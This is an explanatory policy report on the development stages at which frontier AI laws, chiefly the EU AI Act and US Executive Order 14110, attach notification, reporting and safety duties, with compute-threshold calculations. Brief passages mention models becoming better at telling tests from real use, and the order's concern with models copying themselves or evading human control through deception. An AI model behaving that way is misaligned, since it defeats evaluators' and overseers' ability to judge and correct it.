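# At which development stage enacted frontier AI laws attach their obligations

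## The stages of a frontier model's life and the points where a law can attach

Frontier AI laws place safety and transparency duties on companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that develop frontier models. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability, and it can perform many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing code or operating a computer. The European Union, South Korea and three US states have enacted laws on such models since 2024. The US federal government has acted through executive orders and export controls, and China applies filing rules to generative AI services in general.

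The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), in *Toward a Federal Framework*, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks and found that all of them include duties to write and publish a safety framework and to assess and reduce the model's risks. The measures agree much less on when a duty begins. Some duties start while a developer is still planning to train a model, and others start only when customers can use it or when something has gone wrong.

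### From planning to release and after

Before training, the developer chooses the model's size and design, collects and filters the data, and reserves the computing power. The pre-training run, the main and most expensive one, then gives the model its general abilities. The model processes billions or trillions of examples, and when it makes errors, an algorithm corrects its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, such a run takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

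Later training makes the base model usable. Developers train it further on selected examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They typically alternate this training with testing until the model meets their specifications, so testing spans several stages. Some tests look for dangerous abilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping a novice towards a biological weapon. Results from tests before release are an uncertain guide to behaviour in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between the two, and notes that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

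A developer can use a model inside the company well before outsiders get access. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes this internal use from development. The system already performs tasks and produces value, but only within the organisation that built it. Staff may use a version that complies with any request, and the company may let it change experimental code or launch training runs. By then, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that AI wrote roughly 90 percent of the company's code. Outsiders see little of this because no customers, independent researchers or journalists are trying the model. The period can also be long. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, assumes in its cost estimates that firms use a model's research computing several months before its public release.

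A developer can release a model by offering access through a website or a programming interface, which it can later restrict, or by publishing the model's weights (its parameters) for anyone to download. Nobody can recall published weights. Researchers often speak of "internal deployment", but in the US state laws deployment means making a frontier model available to third parties, with some exceptions. A developer can therefore use a model internally for months without having "deployed" it under those laws. The EU term is "placing on the market", which means the first supply of a model on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free. Whether the EU's AI Act applies to a model used only internally is still an open question, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025).

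After release, the developer keeps changing the model by training it further or connecting it to new tools and data. Incidents can occur at this stage or earlier, for instance when someone steals the weights or the model contributes to a serious injury. It is not obvious when a changed model becomes a new one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a model's life broadly, as starting with the large pre-training run and including everything the same developer does to the model afterwards. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

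### Estimating training compute

Most frontier AI laws sort models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which people often confuse with operations per second, a measure of chip speed. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and the US state laws use 10^26.

For a language model that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, the European Commission gives a standard approximation:

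C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the short fragments of text that the model processes. The 6 reflects the work per parameter and token: about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) to produce a prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. Take a model with 10^12 parameters, a trillion, and a training set of 2 × 10^13 tokens:

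6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

That is twelve times the European threshold and a fifth above the American one.

The developer can also reach the same figure by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, each chip's peak speed, and the fraction of that speed the chips achieve. An Nvidia H100 chip peaks at about 989 trillion operations a second. Training the example model on 50,000 H100s takes about 56 days if they run at half their peak speed, and about 94 days if they run at 30 percent, which is within the range Epoch AI assumes for pre-training.

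Either way, the developer has the inputs before training starts, because it must choose P and D to design the run and reserve the chips to carry it out. The cost of a run gives the developer another reason to estimate its compute accurately. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) puts the computing cost of a run of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, using a rental price it calls optimistic and excluding staff and experiments. The European Commission therefore expects developers to estimate compute before the large pre-training run, and to monitor their actual usage if the estimate is below the threshold.

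The estimate is still rough, and the Commission accepts a 30 percent margin of error. For the example model, that gives a range of 8.4 × 10^25 to 1.56 × 10^26 FLOP. That whole range is far above 10^25, but it includes the American threshold of 10^26, so a developer this close to that threshold could not be certain in advance of crossing it.

Whether a model crosses a compute threshold also depends on which computing is counted. The EU figure is cumulative. It includes later training and the computing used to generate private synthetic data, even data the developer discards. It excludes safety testing, failed experiments that yield only lessons for the staff, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for counting pre-training alone, partly because later training usually added only about 1 percent. That reason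 has weakened since about September 2024, when new reinforcement-learning methods made it worthwhile to use far more computing for later training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). A pre-training run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP is below the American threshold, but later training worth another 15 percent brings the total to 1.035 × 10^26, which is above it.

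Training compute is an indirect measure of risk. It correlates with a model's prediction error, which correlates with capability, which correlates with risk, and Heim and Koessler concede that each link is loose. For example, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 beat its predecessor, GPT-4.5, on many useful tasks with less training compute. A developer can also get better answers by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, and *Beyond Training* (2026) found that no existing compute threshold attaches a duty to this computation. The case for measuring training compute is mainly practical, because little else about a model can be measured before it exists.

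### Coverage, trigger, clock and enforcement date

Saying that a law "applies above 10^26 FLOP" leaves open what a company must do and when. Four separate facts determine this, and people often conflate them when discussing these laws.

Coverage determines who falls under the law. Legislators may define it by training compute, annual revenue, kind of service, or a combination of these. The trigger is the fact or event that makes a particular duty apply to a covered company, such as planning a training run or releasing a model. The clock is the time the company then has to comply, counted from a stated event. The enforcement date is the day from which an authority can punish violations.

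The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, its category for the most capable models, to notify the European Commission. They must do so within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine only on 2 August 2026, but it said explicitly that the duty still applied during the year without fines.

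Coverage and trigger are the easiest pair to confuse because a compute threshold can serve as either. In the EU, the prospect of crossing the threshold starts the two-week period. In the US state laws, the 10^26 threshold mainly determines which developers are covered, and the later deployment of a model triggers the release report.

The choice of trigger can shift a deadline by months. Suppose the example model trains for 56 days at a steady pace. It passes 10^25 FLOP on the fifth day and 10^26 on the 47th, and it may not be released for several more months. If the law counts from when the developer foresees that the model will cross a threshold, the time allowed starts running before training begins. If it counts from release, the time starts only after training and any internal use that comes before release.

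### Duties to tell and duties to act

A duty to tell requires a developer to pass on information by notifying an authority of a training run, publishing its safety framework, or reporting an incident. A developer can fulfil every duty of this kind without changing the model. A duty to act requires the developer to assess the model's risks, mitigate them, protect the weights from theft, or withhold the model from release.

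Disclosure duties and conduct duties sometimes overlap. A safety framework is the developer's written account of how it assesses and reduces severe risks. Under the US state laws, an authority can seek penalties from a large developer that departs from its own published framework. Publishing a framework therefore also commits the developer to follow it, though the developer chooses most of what it promises.

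Duties that attach early in development tend to be reporting duties. One reason, according to Heim and Koessler, is that a crude measure such as training compute should trigger only light, reversible obligations, and heavier ones should wait for better evidence. They compare compute thresholds to the US Environmental Protection Agency's screening for contamination, where a concentration above a set level leads to a fuller risk assessment but does not by itself determine the remedy. On this view, a large training run justifies notification, closer study and perhaps some precautions, while tests of the finished model should determine which safeguards it needs.

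Politics has pushed in the same direction. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS found no such provision in the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. Supporters of the lighter approach see disclosure as groundwork for later policy. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of California's law, describes it as a way to generate evidence for that policy, with companies designing their own safety practices and public bodies checking their claims.

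### Why the stage matters

A duty that applies early in development comes before there is evidence about the model, while a later one may come after the model can already do harm. Before the pre-training run, an authority can learn how large the run will be and what the developer expects from it, but nobody can test the model yet, and strict requirements may burden a harmless one. By release there are test results, but the company may have relied on the model internally for months, and once the weights are public no order can recall them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the same trade-off in lawmaking, where governments that act early may choose ineffective rules and governments that wait leave people exposed. According to Kwon and Casper, the habit of attaching duties at market entry comes from product regulation, which assumes that development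 ends before use begins and that the danger comes from use by outsiders. They point to medicines as an alternative, since drug companies must submit trial protocols to the US regulator before and during testing. A duty at release can still come in time to address misuse by the public, but it comes late if the danger is a model acting on its developer's own systems or helping to train its successor.

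The main measures stood as follows in early December 2026.

| Measure | Legal status | Main trigger |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | Developing, or planning to develop, a model above 10^26 operations |
| EU AI Act | Duties apply since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Foreseeing or passing 10^25 FLOP; placing on the market |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary means of showing compliance with the AI Act | Set points in the model's life; placing on the market |
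| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026 | Training compute reaching a threshold |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Being a large frontier developer; deployment |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 | Being a large frontier developer; deployment |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027, some duties in January 2028 | Being a large frontier developer; deployment |
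| China's filing rules | In force | Opening a generative AI service to the public |
| US federal measures of 2026 | Voluntary access framework; separate export-control directive in June 2026 | Planned release; government order |

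## US Executive Order 14110: reporting on training runs while they were planned or under way

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a wide-ranging order on AI. Section 4.2 covered the most powerful models and applied to companies before training began. Before the order, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), only the developers knew the details of their frontier training runs, including how they secured their models.

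An executive order instructs federal agencies, so section 4.2 did not bind developers directly. Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose the reporting duties, and the department did so through a compulsory survey in January 2024. It proposed a permanent rule that September but never finalized it. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

### Who had to report, and what

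The order's text in the Federal Register (2023) covered companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. These companies had to report any current or planned training and the physical and cyber protections around it. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights and how those weights were protected. Once a model existed, they had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what they had done in response. The duty was continuous, so a company would report on the same model at several stages.

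The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether the model could copy itself, find and exploit software vulnerabilities, use software to influence real or virtual events, or help non-state groups obtain biological weapons.

The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a general model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples included enabling powerful cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards to prevent users from accessing these abilities.

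For planned models, the order used training compute in place of tests of these abilities. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained primarily on biological sequence data such as DNA. As of July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no developer that had officially reported a model meeting the general threshold, but they knew of one model that appeared to meet the biological threshold. The order was therefore aimed almost entirely at future models.

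Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had a separate duty to report its existence, location and total computing power, even if they trained no models themselves. The interim threshold was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, in machines that shared a single data centre and had network links of over 100 gigabits per second. A cluster running at that peak would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days.

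Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The 50,000 chips that train the example model would therefore fall below the cluster threshold, even though the model would exceed the model threshold. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) noted that the cluster duty would miss some facilities able to train frontier models, but predicted that it would still identify the companies that mattered.

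Section 4.2 also covered foreign developers who rent American computing power. Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign customer using more than 10^26 operations to train a model on a cluster of that size. The legal basis for this requirement was the president's emergency economic powers. The department had drafted such a rule by late January 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024).

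### The Defense Production Act

Biden imposed the duties on developers and cluster owners under the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the act's main uses are to make companies give priority to federal contracts and to expand the production of critical goods through loans, purchases and subsidies.

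Section 4.2 used section 705, a less familiar part of the act that lets the president require reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony from any person, as far as necessary or appropriate to administer the act. Congress specified that the power includes gathering information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. An earlier executive order had delegated the power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office that also administers export controls.

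BIS explained the link to defence in its proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024). It argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and signals-intelligence equipment already used AI models and would need more capable ones to stay competitive. In its view, the government therefore needed to know how many companies were building such models, whether the models were reliable enough for military use, and how well the companies protected them from attack. The government also needed the results of tests for dangerous abilities, to prepare for adversaries who might use the same technology.

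### What the government collected in 2024

On 26 January 2024, BIS sent its compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government* reported that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said at the time that companies would have to tell the department whenever they trained a new large language model, and share their safety data.

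BIS later confirmed that it had collected information through the survey. The answers are confidential because section 705 forbids publishing them unless the president determines that withholding them would harm the national defence. The closest thing to a public result is the proposed rule's estimate that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

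BIS proposed on 11 September 2024 to replace the single survey with regular reports. The rule would have covered US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. They would have had to notify BIS by email if they were conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS kept the cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second but raised the networking speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the wording about a single data centre. It left the biological models to a separate survey.

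The six-month window defined "demonstrating an intent to develop", a phrase the order had left open. Notices were due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, so a company reporting on 15 April would list everything it planned until 15 October. BIS would then send questions on the subjects in section 4.2 and on any other matter of safety, reliability or national security. The company had 30 calendar days to answer. It had 14 days to correct an incomplete notice or answer. If BIS asked it to clarify a point, it had seven days to respond but could request more time. A company that stopped all such activity still had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

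Because the notification dates were fixed, BIS might not learn of a training run until it was well under way. Suppose a company that already has its chips decides on 20 April to train the example model and starts on 1 June. It has just missed the April date, so its first notice is due on 15 July, the 45th day of a 56-day run. Even if BIS sends its questions that same day, the company's 30 days to answer end well after training finishes on 26 July. If the company had decided a week earlier, BIS would have known about the run 47 days before it began. The EU's two-week notification period avoids this problem because it does not depend on fixed dates.

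BIS also did not say whether several training runs on one model counted together towards the threshold. It defined training broadly enough to include later reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, but it set the threshold for a "training run". A developer whose pre-training stayed just below 10^26 operations could therefore have argued that it had nothing to report.

BIS accepted comments on the proposed rule until 11 October 2024. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as a proposal in mid-November. BIS did not finalise it before Biden left office.

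### A duty to tell only

Neither section 4.2 nor the proposed rule gave the Commerce Department power to stop a training run or delay a release. A company could give notice, begin training the next day, and continue while BIS waited for answers to its questions. Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser on AI, said officials wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public", according to Mintz's *Biden’s AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones* (2024). But if a report had shown that a model was unsafe, the government would have needed another law to keep it off the market.

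The order required companies to describe any protections they had for their weights and report any red-team tests they had done, but it did not require them to protect the weights or run the tests. Heim and Koessler nevertheless thought the reporting would push companies strongly towards doing both, since a developer with nothing to report would look irresponsible to its regulator. That pressure depends on honest answers, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the government had no independent technical means of checking whether a company had disclosed all its runs or counted their compute correctly. Section 705 does allow inspections of records and premises, but the procedure BIS proposed relied on written answers.

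### Objections on authority and burden

The main legal objection was that Biden had stretched a law about producing goods into one about regulating AI. Mehra (2025) made this case in detail in *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. Past presidents had used the act for concrete needs such as Korean War supplies, rare earth minerals and vaccines, and AI was not in short supply. Mehra conceded that section 705 is broadly worded, but the president may use it only to administer the act, whose purpose is to ensure the supply of goods and services critical to defence. Mehra thought reports on training runs looked more like groundwork for future regulation. A court might also have applied the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find that Congress has delegated a power of great economic or political significance unless it clearly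 said so.

The government could best reply by citing the clause on industry studies, which authorises it to gather information even when nothing is in short supply. Mehra's criticism also relies heavily on the order's wider aims, such as labelling AI-generated content and preventing discrimination, whereas section 4.2 refers specifically to national defence and critical infrastructure. The industry studies clause supports a survey more clearly than it supports quarterly reports with no end date, so the permanent rule would have been easier to challenge than the January 2024 survey. Even Mehra thought courts would probably let a president require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, if the order showed a concrete connection to defence. Biden's order was revoked before any court ruled on the question.

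Mehra argued that detailed disclosures would require specialised staff and could delay products, but acknowledged that specific dollar figures were not readily available. BIS estimated that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the work. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one person's time. BIS's forecast could be too low, but the cost would have to be many times higher to be significant compared with a training run whose computing alone costs tens of millions of dollars. The argument about delay is even weaker, because no company had to wait for BIS before releasing a model.

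Omaar (2024) objected to compute thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The objection is weaker here because a company whose model crossed the threshold only had to answer questions.

### Revocation, and what remains

Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office through *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which cancelled 78 orders and memoranda. Three days later he signed *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which directed officials to review agencies' actions under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that impeded American dominance in AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) justified the revocation by citing "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" that would stifle innovation. That fact sheet and some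 later accounts mistakenly attribute the revocation to Executive Order 14179. Trump's letter to Congress, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), attributes it to Executive Order 14148.

As of early December 2026, there is no general federal duty to report training runs. In December 2025 the White House (2025) directed the head of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting standard for AI models, but this placed no duty on developers. The June 2026 executive order provides for voluntary oversight but not licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

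The power behind the 2024 survey came from section 705 of the Defense Production Act, so revoking Biden's order did not remove it. The Commerce Department could send developers another survey as long as that section stays in force. Congress has to renew most of the act periodically. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* gives 30 September 2026 as the latest expiry date and does not list section 705 among the exceptions. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that the administration was still announcing new uses of the act's authorities in mid-October, which suggests that they outlasted that date.

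## The EU AI Act: notification when a large training run is foreseen, further duties around market placement

Since August 2025, the European Union has required a company that is about to train a very large model to tell the authorities, if possible before the run begins. The United States gave up a similar requirement in January 2025. The EU duty comes from the AI Act, a regulation that entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of the act covers finished AI systems and their uses, but Chapter V covers general-purpose models. The European Commission alone enforces that chapter, through its AI Office.

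Chapter V of the EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission when it foresees that training a model will take more than 10^25 FLOP (Article 52). Articles 53 and 55 impose heavier duties, including documentation, risk assessment, incident reporting and security. The act ties these duties to placing the model on the market, but does not make clear whether any apply earlier.

### The presumption at 10^25 FLOP

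Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the act defines as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". A model is presumed to have such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, unless the developer persuades the Commission otherwise. The Commission can adjust the threshold, or supplement it with benchmarks, through secondary legislation.

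The Commission can also designate a model that has not reached the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific advisory panel. The developer's duties start when the Commission informs the developer of the decision, and the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. Designation covers models that reach the frontier with little training compute, but the Commission first needs evidence about the model, so duties will usually start later than they would under the presumption.

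### Notification before or during training

Under Article 52(1), the developer must notify the Commission "without delay", and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". That last phrase is what allows the duty to arise before training. Recital 112 justifies it by the planning that a large run requires. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties on their own.)

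The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out a procedure for this early notice. The developer should estimate the model's total training compute before starting the large pre-training run. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the two-week notification period begins. Otherwise, the developer must keep checking actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life, and notify the Commission if it becomes clear that the total will pass the threshold.

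The company in the American example decided on 20 April to train the example model and started on 1 June. Under BIS's proposed rule, its first notice was due on 15 July. If the company made its estimate on the day of the decision, its EU deadline was 4 May, four weeks before the run started.

Suppose another company estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a smaller model and sends no notice. Midway through the project, it decides to add reinforcement learning that will use another 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The total will be 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, so the two-week notice period starts with that decision, even if the extra training is months away.

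The act sets no minimum interval between the notice and the start of training. A developer might finish its estimate on the day the run begins and take the full two weeks allowed to notify the Commission. By then the example model would have used 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter of its total. Deliberately delaying the notice would breach the requirement to notify without delay, but the Commission would find it hard to prove when a company first knew its model would meet the threshold.

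The notice can be short, but it must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. For a model above the compute threshold, the European Commission asks for the estimate to two significant figures, such as 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and a description of how the developer arrived at it, including any approximations. The American survey, under section 4.2, also required information about security, ownership of the weights and red-team results. The Commission learns from an EU notice that a large model is coming and how large it will be, but little about what the developer expects the model to do.

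Under Article 52, a developer can start training without waiting for a reply to its notice, or even before sending it. If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model as having systemic risk once the Commission finds out. The developer's other duties then date from the moment the model met the condition, and the Commission can fine the developer. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets, but Article 52 sets no deadline for adding a notified model.

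### Contesting the classification

When it notifies, a developer may argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. According to the European Commission, the natural argument is that the model will not match the most advanced ones. The developer should support this claim with benchmark results or, if the model does not exist yet, with forecasts based on how performance has grown with scale. The Commission also strongly advises developers to describe the model's architecture, size, training data and expected use of tools. A developer that contests this classification therefore has to reveal far more than one that only notifies.

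The standard changes over time because the Commission does not treat "the most advanced models" as a fixed level of ability. It also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. The provider of a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has a plausible case if leading models use ten times as much compute. The provider of the example model, at twelve times the threshold, would have a much harder case to make.

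A developer cannot avoid the classification by citing safeguards it has built or plans to build, because in the Commission's view the model still poses the risks those safeguards are meant to control. The developer can instead use them to fulfil its duty to mitigate risk. Under Executive Order 14110, safeguards likewise did not take a model out of the order's definition.

Contesting the classification does not suspend any duties. If the Commission rejects the developer's arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. Before rejecting them, it must send the developer a draft decision and hear its reply. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end only on the day the developer learns of the decision. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially, or if it learns that the information it gave was substantially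 incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

Article 52 provides for the arguments to come with the notification, which may be due before training starts. A developer then has to argue from forecasts about a model that nobody has tested. Forecasts of benchmark scores may be fairly good for a model that resembles its predecessors, but forecasts are least reliable for unexpected abilities, which are a large part of the reason for watching such models.

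### What counts as placing on the market

The second step depends on "placing on the market", a concept the act borrows from EU product law. Articles 3(9) and 3(10) together define it as the first commercial supply of a model on the Union market, whether paid or free.

The distribution channel makes little difference to whether a model counts as placed on the EU market. The European Commission's examples include a programming interface, a cloud service, a software library, a public repository for downloads and a physical copy. A model also reaches the market inside a chatbot or a mobile application. Another example is copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure, so a restricted preview for a few European business customers would probably count too. Using a model in internal processes also counts if those processes are essential for serving third parties or affect people's rights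 in the Union.

The act covers a free chatbot if the company offers it as part of its business. Non-commercial supply is a harder case. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, an academic chapter, lists non-commercial models among the issues that may create loopholes. It also finds tensions between the act and the Commission's guidelines, but it does not examine the duties for models with systemic risk.

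The Act defines placing on the market as the first supply of a model, so a developer does it only once for each model. The Commission interprets "model" broadly, so a version improved with more reinforcement learning counts as the same model, and the developer updates its existing documents rather than preparing new ones.

Article 53 contains the duties that depend most clearly on market placement. They apply to general-purpose models as a class, which the Commission identifies by a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. A model above that threshold does not qualify as general-purpose if it can do only one narrow task, such as transcribing speech.

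The developer must prepare technical documentation on the model's design, training, data, computing and energy use, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training content. Developers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the documentation and product-builder information duties under certain conditions.

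Some of this work has to happen long before release. Under its copyright policy, a developer must identify and respect the wishes of rights holders who have reserved their works, which it can only do while collecting the training data. The European Commission therefore expects developers to apply the policy throughout a model's life. The training summary is easier to leave until later, if the developer has kept records of the data it used.

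### Whether duties exist before market placement

Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. As the European Commission summarises them, the developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. These are mostly duties to act, so it matters whether they start during training or at release.

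The act imposes the Article 55 obligations on the "provider". Article 3(3) defines a provider of a general-purpose model as someone who develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark. The Commission, however, treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run and expects continuous risk assessment from then on. On a literal reading, a company in the middle of that run is not yet the model's provider, because it has not placed the model on the market, so Article 55 does not yet apply to anyone.

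Several other passages support that narrow reading. Article 2(1) applies the act to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union". The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity before that point. Under Recital 97, the obligations should apply "once" the models are on the market. Taken at face value, these passages allow a developer to train and test a model for months with no duty under Article 55.

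The broad reading of "provider" starts from the early notice required by Article 52. Recital 112 describes providers who know "before the training is completed" that their model will pass the threshold, so the legislators used the word for companies whose models were still in training. If a developer became a provider only at release, the early notice would lose most of its purpose, because it would cover little more than models already on the market that were about to receive further training.

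Article 55's own wording also suggests that its duties apply during development. Paragraph 1(b), reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, names "development" alongside market placement and use as a source of the risks that providers must assess and mitigate. Recital 114 calls for measures "along the entire model's lifecycle", and recital 115 does the same for cybersecurity. The Commission has adopted this approach, taking the view that the duties apply from the moment a model meets one of the conditions in Article 51.

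A defender of the narrow reading can answer part of this. The word "development" in Article 55 may describe where a risk comes from, not when the provider must assess it. The provider could then fulfil the duty at release by examining risks that arose from earlier choices, such as the selection of training data. Recitals cannot extend a duty beyond the articles. Article 52 shows that one duty begins early, but its special wording about future events could imply that the others do not.

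An intermediate reading relies on the developer's intention. When the act's model rules first applied, the European Commission expected notices from companies that were training or planning a model "with a view to placing" it on the market. The Commission's question-and-answer page similarly refers to notifying the AI Office about models "to be placed on the EU market". On this view, a company becomes bound during training if it intends to place the model on the EU market. This reading fits the definition of a provider better than the broadest reading does. It works well for companies that sell access to models, but less well for a company that says it has not decided whether to release its model.

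Alternatively, the duty might take effect only at release but then cover the model's whole development. A developer that had assessed nothing during training would then be in breach as soon as it released the model, and later testing could not fully remedy the breach. The AI Office could not act against the company during training, but the company would have nearly as much reason to comply as if the duty already applied.

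The readings produce different results when something goes wrong before release. Suppose the example model finishes training in July, its developer plans to launch it in December, and thieves copy the weights in September. The AI Office considers the duty to report serious incidents to cover theft of the weights. On the broad reading, the developer has to report the theft, and weak security was already a breach. If the duties start only at release, the developer had no duty under Article 55 to protect the weights in September or to report their theft.

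Supporters of early duties also disagree slightly about when the duties begin. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) says they begin at the start of the pre-training run. The Commission's statement about meeting the conditions in Article 51 suggests they begin later, when the model passes 10^25 FLOP. The difference hardly matters for the example model, which passes that threshold on the fifth day, but a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in a single run passes it after about 91 percent of its training compute.

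The broad reading is clearly stronger for notification, because Article 52 refers to future events and makes little sense otherwise. The case is closer for Article 55. Its text supports a duty that covers development, but does not settle whether the AI Office can enforce that duty before the model reaches the market. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a binding answer. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* separates the question of when duties begin from whether the act covers models that stay inside the company, and gives Article 55 as an example of duties that may precede public release for models the act already covers.

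Developers cannot safely rely on the narrow reading in the meantime, because the Commission enforces the act according to its own guidelines. Those that have signed the EU code of practice have in any case agreed to assess risks during development. The AI Office also encourages informal cooperation during training, especially for models with systemic risk. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Its power to recall a model from the market can be used only after release.

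### Application dates and the 2026 amendment

The duties in Chapter V have applied since 2 August 2025. If a company was training a model with systemic risk on that day, or planning to, and meant to release it afterwards, it had until 16 August to notify the Commission. The Commission could already decide on contested classifications and designate models, but it could not yet use its enforcement powers to demand information, order measures or impose fines. The AI Office promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories of the code of practice as acting in good faith if they had not yet carried out every commitment.

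The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now request information, evaluate models, require risk mitigation, and recall a model from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They need not retrain such a model or make it "unlearn" data where that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden, but they must disclose and justify each such case. The European Commission applies the later date to these models throughout their lifecycle and defines a model broadly, which gives some developers a considerable advantage. If a company released a model in May 2025 and has been training it further since, the result still counts as the old model. A competitor that began a new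 pre-training run in the autumn of 2025 does not get the extension, even if the two products are equally capable.

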